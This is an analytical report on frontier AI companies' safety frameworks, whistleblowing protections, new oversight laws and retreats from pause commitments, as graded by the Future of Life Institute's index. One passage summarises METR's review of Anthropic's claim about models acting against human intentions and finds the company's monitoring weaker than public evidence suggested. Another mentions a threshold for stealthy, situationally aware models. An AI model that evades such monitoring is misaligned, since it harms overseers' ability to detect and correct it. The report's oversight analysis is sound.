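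Meta told FLI that it is developing a new procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. But the Chief AI Officer also approves releases, so a complaint about a dangerous release would go to the person who approved it.

The evidence against Google is weaker. One AI engineer says the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes his account. A sales employee claimed that Google retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual misconduct, but a tribunal judge dismissed all her claims. Her case is weak evidence of whether a DeepMind researcher could safely report a dangerous model.

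Reviewers pointed to OpenAI's firing of the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The company had also faced criticism in 2024 for tying departing employees' shares to non-disparagement agreements. It said it had dropped the practice and had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

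Alibaba Cloud's case dates from 2021, when its parent company, Alibaba, fired an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Alibaba said she had spread false information. FLI suggests giving cases from the last two years twice the weight of older ones, so this one should count for less.

Anthropic has the cleanest recent record of the leading companies. It admitted using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, renounced them in July 2024, and has had no publicly reported retaliation case since the index's Summer 2025 edition.

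### Does anyone outside now hold the companies to their frameworks?

The panel has wanted outside checks since the first edition, and in Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute also called for legally binding oversight. In Summer 2026 the panel welcomed new laws but warned that they would matter only if governments enforced them rigorously.

| Measure | Does it hold a company to its own framework? |
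|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through fines, but without a required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly makes the company publish one and report incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | It could, depending on what the auditors check |
| EU code of practice | Only indirectly, through the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | Unclear until the standards appear |
| METR's review of Anthropic | No, it tests a claim about risk |

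SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication of safety frameworks and lets California fine a developer for violating its own. It also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Without an audit, the state may depend on staff to learn of such problems.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for companies of that size.

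Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to what the panel asked for. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could catch breaches that outsiders miss if they compare a company's conduct with its framework, but if they only confirm that the right documents exist, the audits will be the box-ticking exercise the panel fears.

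The EU code is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and regulators enforce the Act rather than the code. Companies can also sign only some chapters, as xAI did when it accepted the one on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

The White House accord will produce auditors sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord covers all five companies whose frameworks the panel graded, since SpaceX owns xAI. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards for internal controls, which are not due until 31 January 2027.

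METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

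METR cannot make Anthropic change anything, but it saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. FLI's reviewers work mainly from public documents, so they would have had no way to discover that.

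## How did the grades move as companies rewrote their frameworks?

Between December 2024 and Summer 2026, the panel raised its Safety Frameworks grade for all five companies that now have a framework. Over the same period, four of the five weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The table lists each company's overall grade first and its Safety Frameworks grade second.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
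|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C / D+ | C+ / C | C+ / C+ | C+ / B- |
| OpenAI | D+ / D- | C / C | C+ / C+ | C / C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ / D- | C- / D+ | C / C+ | C / C |
| Meta | F / F | D / D+ | D / D+ | D+ / C- |
| xAI | D- / F | D / D+ | D / D+ | F / D |

Framework grades mostly rose faster than overall grades. Anthropic's framework score was 1.67 in the first edition and at least 2.7 in the latest, while its overall score rose only from 2.13 to 2.66. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Google DeepMind caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on frameworks but slipped back in the next edition.

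xAI's two grades moved in opposite directions. Its framework grade is higher than in December 2024, but its overall grade has fallen to an F. It lost 0.52 points overall between the last two editions, and its framework grade can account for at most about 0.12 of that. Lower grades for governance and information sharing explain much of the rest.

### What did the companies rewrite?

This table lists the main revisions, with the framework grades from the editions before and after each one.

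| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first framework, 2025 | F | D+ |
| xAI's draft, February 2025 | F | D+ |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | D- | C |
| Google DeepMind's version 2.0, 2025 | D- | D+ |
| Meta's version 1.1, July 2025 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI's final framework, August 2025 | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind's version 3.0, 2025 | D+ | C+ |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, 2026 | C+ | B- |
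| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind's version 3.1, April 2026 | C+ | C |

The panel probably read version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in Summer 2025 and version 3.0 in Winter 2025, judging by the order of these two 2025 versions.

Many of these revisions broadened the frameworks. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP to cover cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are outside the RSP's thresholds. Meta added loss of control as a risk and promised to publish a report on risks and safeguards with each major release. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that can act stealthily and recognise their own situation. OpenAI narrowed its framework in one respect by removing persuasion, which was one of its four tracked risks in December 2024.

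### What happened to the promises to pause?

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards are not ready. In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute compared the old and new wording of these commitments for the four companies that had retreated from them.

| Company | Old commitment | What replaced it | Competitor condition |
|---|---|---|---|
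| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fall behind | Delay "as needed" while it believes it has a significant lead | Yes |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold | Nothing | None recorded |
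| Meta | Stop development at Critical; do not release at High | Continue with mitigations | None recorded |

A competitor condition lets a company relax a safeguard or reconsider a pause because of what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic made its promise in the first version of the RSP, in 2023, and made it more flexible before the first panel read it. The Future of Life Institute summarised the October 2024 version in its first grading sheet. According to that summary, if a model crossed a threshold before Anthropic had the required safeguards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of protection. If those fell short, Anthropic would take stronger steps, such as withdrawing the model or deleting its weights. It would also restrict training of more powerful models until its security was good enough. The summary includes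 no exception for competitors.

In version 3 of its safety framework, Anthropic separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic has replaced some of its own hard commitments with public goals. Its remaining promise to delay applies only while Anthropic itself judges that it is well ahead.

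OpenAI's change is harder to judge because the Future of Life Institute compares an old rule about releasing models with a new rule about developing them. OpenAI's old framework also had a development rule, which let work on a critical-risk model continue if safeguards reduced the risk to high. That is fairly close to the present rule. OpenAI more clearly loosened its framework in April 2025, when it added a provision that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

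OpenAI put limits on that exception. It must say publicly that it is making the adjustment, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The Safety Frameworks sheet lists these limits, but the comparison of pause wording leaves them out.

The comparison also makes Google DeepMind's original promise look firmer than it was. In version 1.0, the company said it "would put on hold further deployment or development", and the Summer 2026 sheet ends the quotation there. The December 2024 sheet includes the rest of the sentence, which allowed the company to "implement additional protocols" instead, such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind did later weaken this commitment. In version 2.0 it said only that its response might involve a pause, and from version 3.0 onwards it made no commitment to pause. It still requires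 an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release.

Meta's retreat is the clearest. Meta classifies a model as Critical if, among other things, continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It used to promise to stop developing such a model and now promises to "develop with mitigations". The new rule would have the same effect as the old one if the mitigations worked, but it removes the safeguard in case they don't.

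xAI is not among the four, probably because it had no comparable promise to withdraw. In its February 2025 draft, crossing a threshold triggered stricter safeguards, but xAI dropped that link in the final version.

### Is a lone pause a bad idea?

The Future of Life Institute reports detailed reasons only for Anthropic. The company argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so applying strong safeguards regardless of what competitors do could be counterproductive. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, less careful companies will soon have the most capable models, and the careful company may lose its influence over research and regulation.

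This argument is serious when a reckless rival is close behind. It also explains why Anthropic ties its promise to having a lead, since a company that is well ahead can wait without being overtaken. But the promise then lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The argument also assumes that the company that would pause is more careful than its rivals, and every company can believe that about itself.

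Reviewers replied that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose three companies each promise strict safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. Once the least careful company does so, the other two could loosen their safeguards without breaking their promises. OpenAI's limits would slow this, because it must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, but its minimum level of protection would still depend on that rival's.

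The panel overstated how many companies have these conditions. It applied one reviewer's criticism, that strict application "is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", to "all the developers". The grading sheets record an explicit competitor condition only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta arguably has something close to one, since a model can count as Critical if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta's model might not meet that test if a rival had a similar one. The panel did not make this point.

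The companies' earlier pledge at Seoul is a stronger objection. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The summary mentions no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic may be right that such a promise is unwise, but it and the other three companies had made it.

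A conditional promise could still be useful if it helped companies stop together. Anthropic and OpenAI both say companies should be able to slow down or stop work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. So the companies have weakened promises they could keep alone before agreeing on a joint one.

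The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3 and restore the credibility of its commitments. It gives Google DeepMind similar advice. Its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta don't mention pauses, although it lists both among the companies that retreated.

### Why did the grades rise while the promises weakened?

None of the four companies got a lower framework grade in the first edition published after it weakened its pause commitment. OpenAI's score rose by at least 1.1 points after it added its competitor condition. Google DeepMind's grade rose from a D- to a D+ after it changed a definite pause to a possible one. Its grade rose again to a C+ in Winter 2025, when the panel may have read version 3.0, which dropped the commitment.

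For Meta and xAI, the biggest gain came from publishing anything at all, so the higher grades don't mean that reviewers liked the weaker promises. Both companies had an average of 0.35 in December 2024, when neither had a framework, and both got a D+ in the next edition, even though xAI's framework was still a draft.

The Future of Life Institute also changed its grading sheet. In December 2024, the sheet had separate rows for conditional pauses, internal adherence to the framework, and outside assurance that a company was following it. By Summer 2025, the institute had adopted four broad risk-management headings, none of them about pauses. A company can now get credit for identifying more risks, describing more safeguards and naming more officials, but if it drops a conditional pause, that change has no obvious place in the grade.

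In Summer 2026, FLI put the comparison of old and new pause wording under Existential Safety, not in the Safety Frameworks sheet. Anthropic's Existential Safety grade rose from a D to a D+. Reviewers knew about the retreat, because they criticised it at length when they discussed safety frameworks. They seem to have decided that Anthropic's more detailed text outweighed it, or at least that it was not a reason to lower the grade. The individual grades, which are confidential, might show which.

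Withdrawing the old promises may also have had little effect on the grades because the promises were vague. In December 2024 the panel complained that no company had properly defined when it would pause, so those commitments did little to raise the first set of grades.

By Summer 2026, FLI had also replaced its demanding 2024 grade descriptions, which required external enforcement for an A. The panel had changed too, and three of its seven members had not graded the first edition. With so few reviewers, and not all of them grading every domain, a change in members could easily move an average grade.

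### How much of the movement comes from the rewriting?

OpenAI did not revise its framework between April 2025 and the end of the Summer 2026 evidence period, so the panel read the same document for three editions. The panel gave it a C, then a C+, then another C+. The rise from C to C+ therefore can't have come from a revision.

The change could have come from the two new reviewers who joined in Winter 2025, or from a slightly more generous reading of the same text. Reviewers could also reasonably have given the framework more credit after seeing OpenAI apply it. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company reported that its Safety Advisory Group had classified one version of the model as High and required safeguards before release. These are guesses, because the reviewers did not explain the change.

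xAI is a second check. The panel had its August 2025 framework in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but lowered the grade from a D+ to a D. xAI had stopped answering FLI's survey, which supplies some of the evidence about safety teams, so the reviewers may have had less to go on.

A framework grade can move by one step in either direction when the framework hasn't changed. Anthropic's rise from a C+ to a B- after version 3 was also one step, as were Meta's rise to a C- and Google DeepMind's fall to a C in the same edition. Any of these changes could have been caused by the new text, but they are too small to be good evidence that it was. A C+ can be as high as 2.69 and a B- as low as 2.70, and the Summer 2026 report gives only letter grades for each domain.

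Most of the larger rises came between the first two editions, when OpenAI went from a D- to a C, and Meta and xAI from an F to a D+. Rewriting probably explains more of these rises. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said at the time that OpenAI had outlined a more robust approach to managing risk. But between the same editions, FLI also replaced the eight indicators in this domain with four, and the panel lost two members and gained one. Nobody regraded the old frameworks under the new indicators, so the effects can't be separated. A fair test would have one panel grade both versions of each framework, with the dates removed.

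Google DeepMind's grade rose later, from a D+ to a C+ between the two 2025 editions, and the rise was as large as Meta's and xAI's. Both editions used the same headings, so version 3.0 of its framework is a more plausible cause. But OpenAI's grade rose one step at the same time without any revision to its framework, so the larger panel or more generous grading may explain part of Google DeepMind's rise too.

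FLI says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. The indicators in this domain have been largely stable since Summer 2025, so readers can reasonably compare grades across the last three editions if they ignore changes of a single step. Comparisons with the December 2024 edition are much less reliable.

### What has happened since the evidence closed?

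The panel's latest grades don't cover changes companies made after 3 June 2026. Later that month Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. In both cases a government imposed the restriction, rather than a company acting under its own framework.

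On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and Anthropic intends to use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

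Anthropic's framework probably did not require the training delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and version 3 of the framework promises to delay "as needed", which lets Anthropic decide when a delay is needed. That wording also makes it hard for an outsider to prove that the delay was optional. Under the October 2024 version, an outsider could at least have asked whether Anthropic had met the security standard it had set for training a more powerful model.

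The delay also complicates Anthropic's case against acting alone, since Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to stop. But a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and it may also achieve much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
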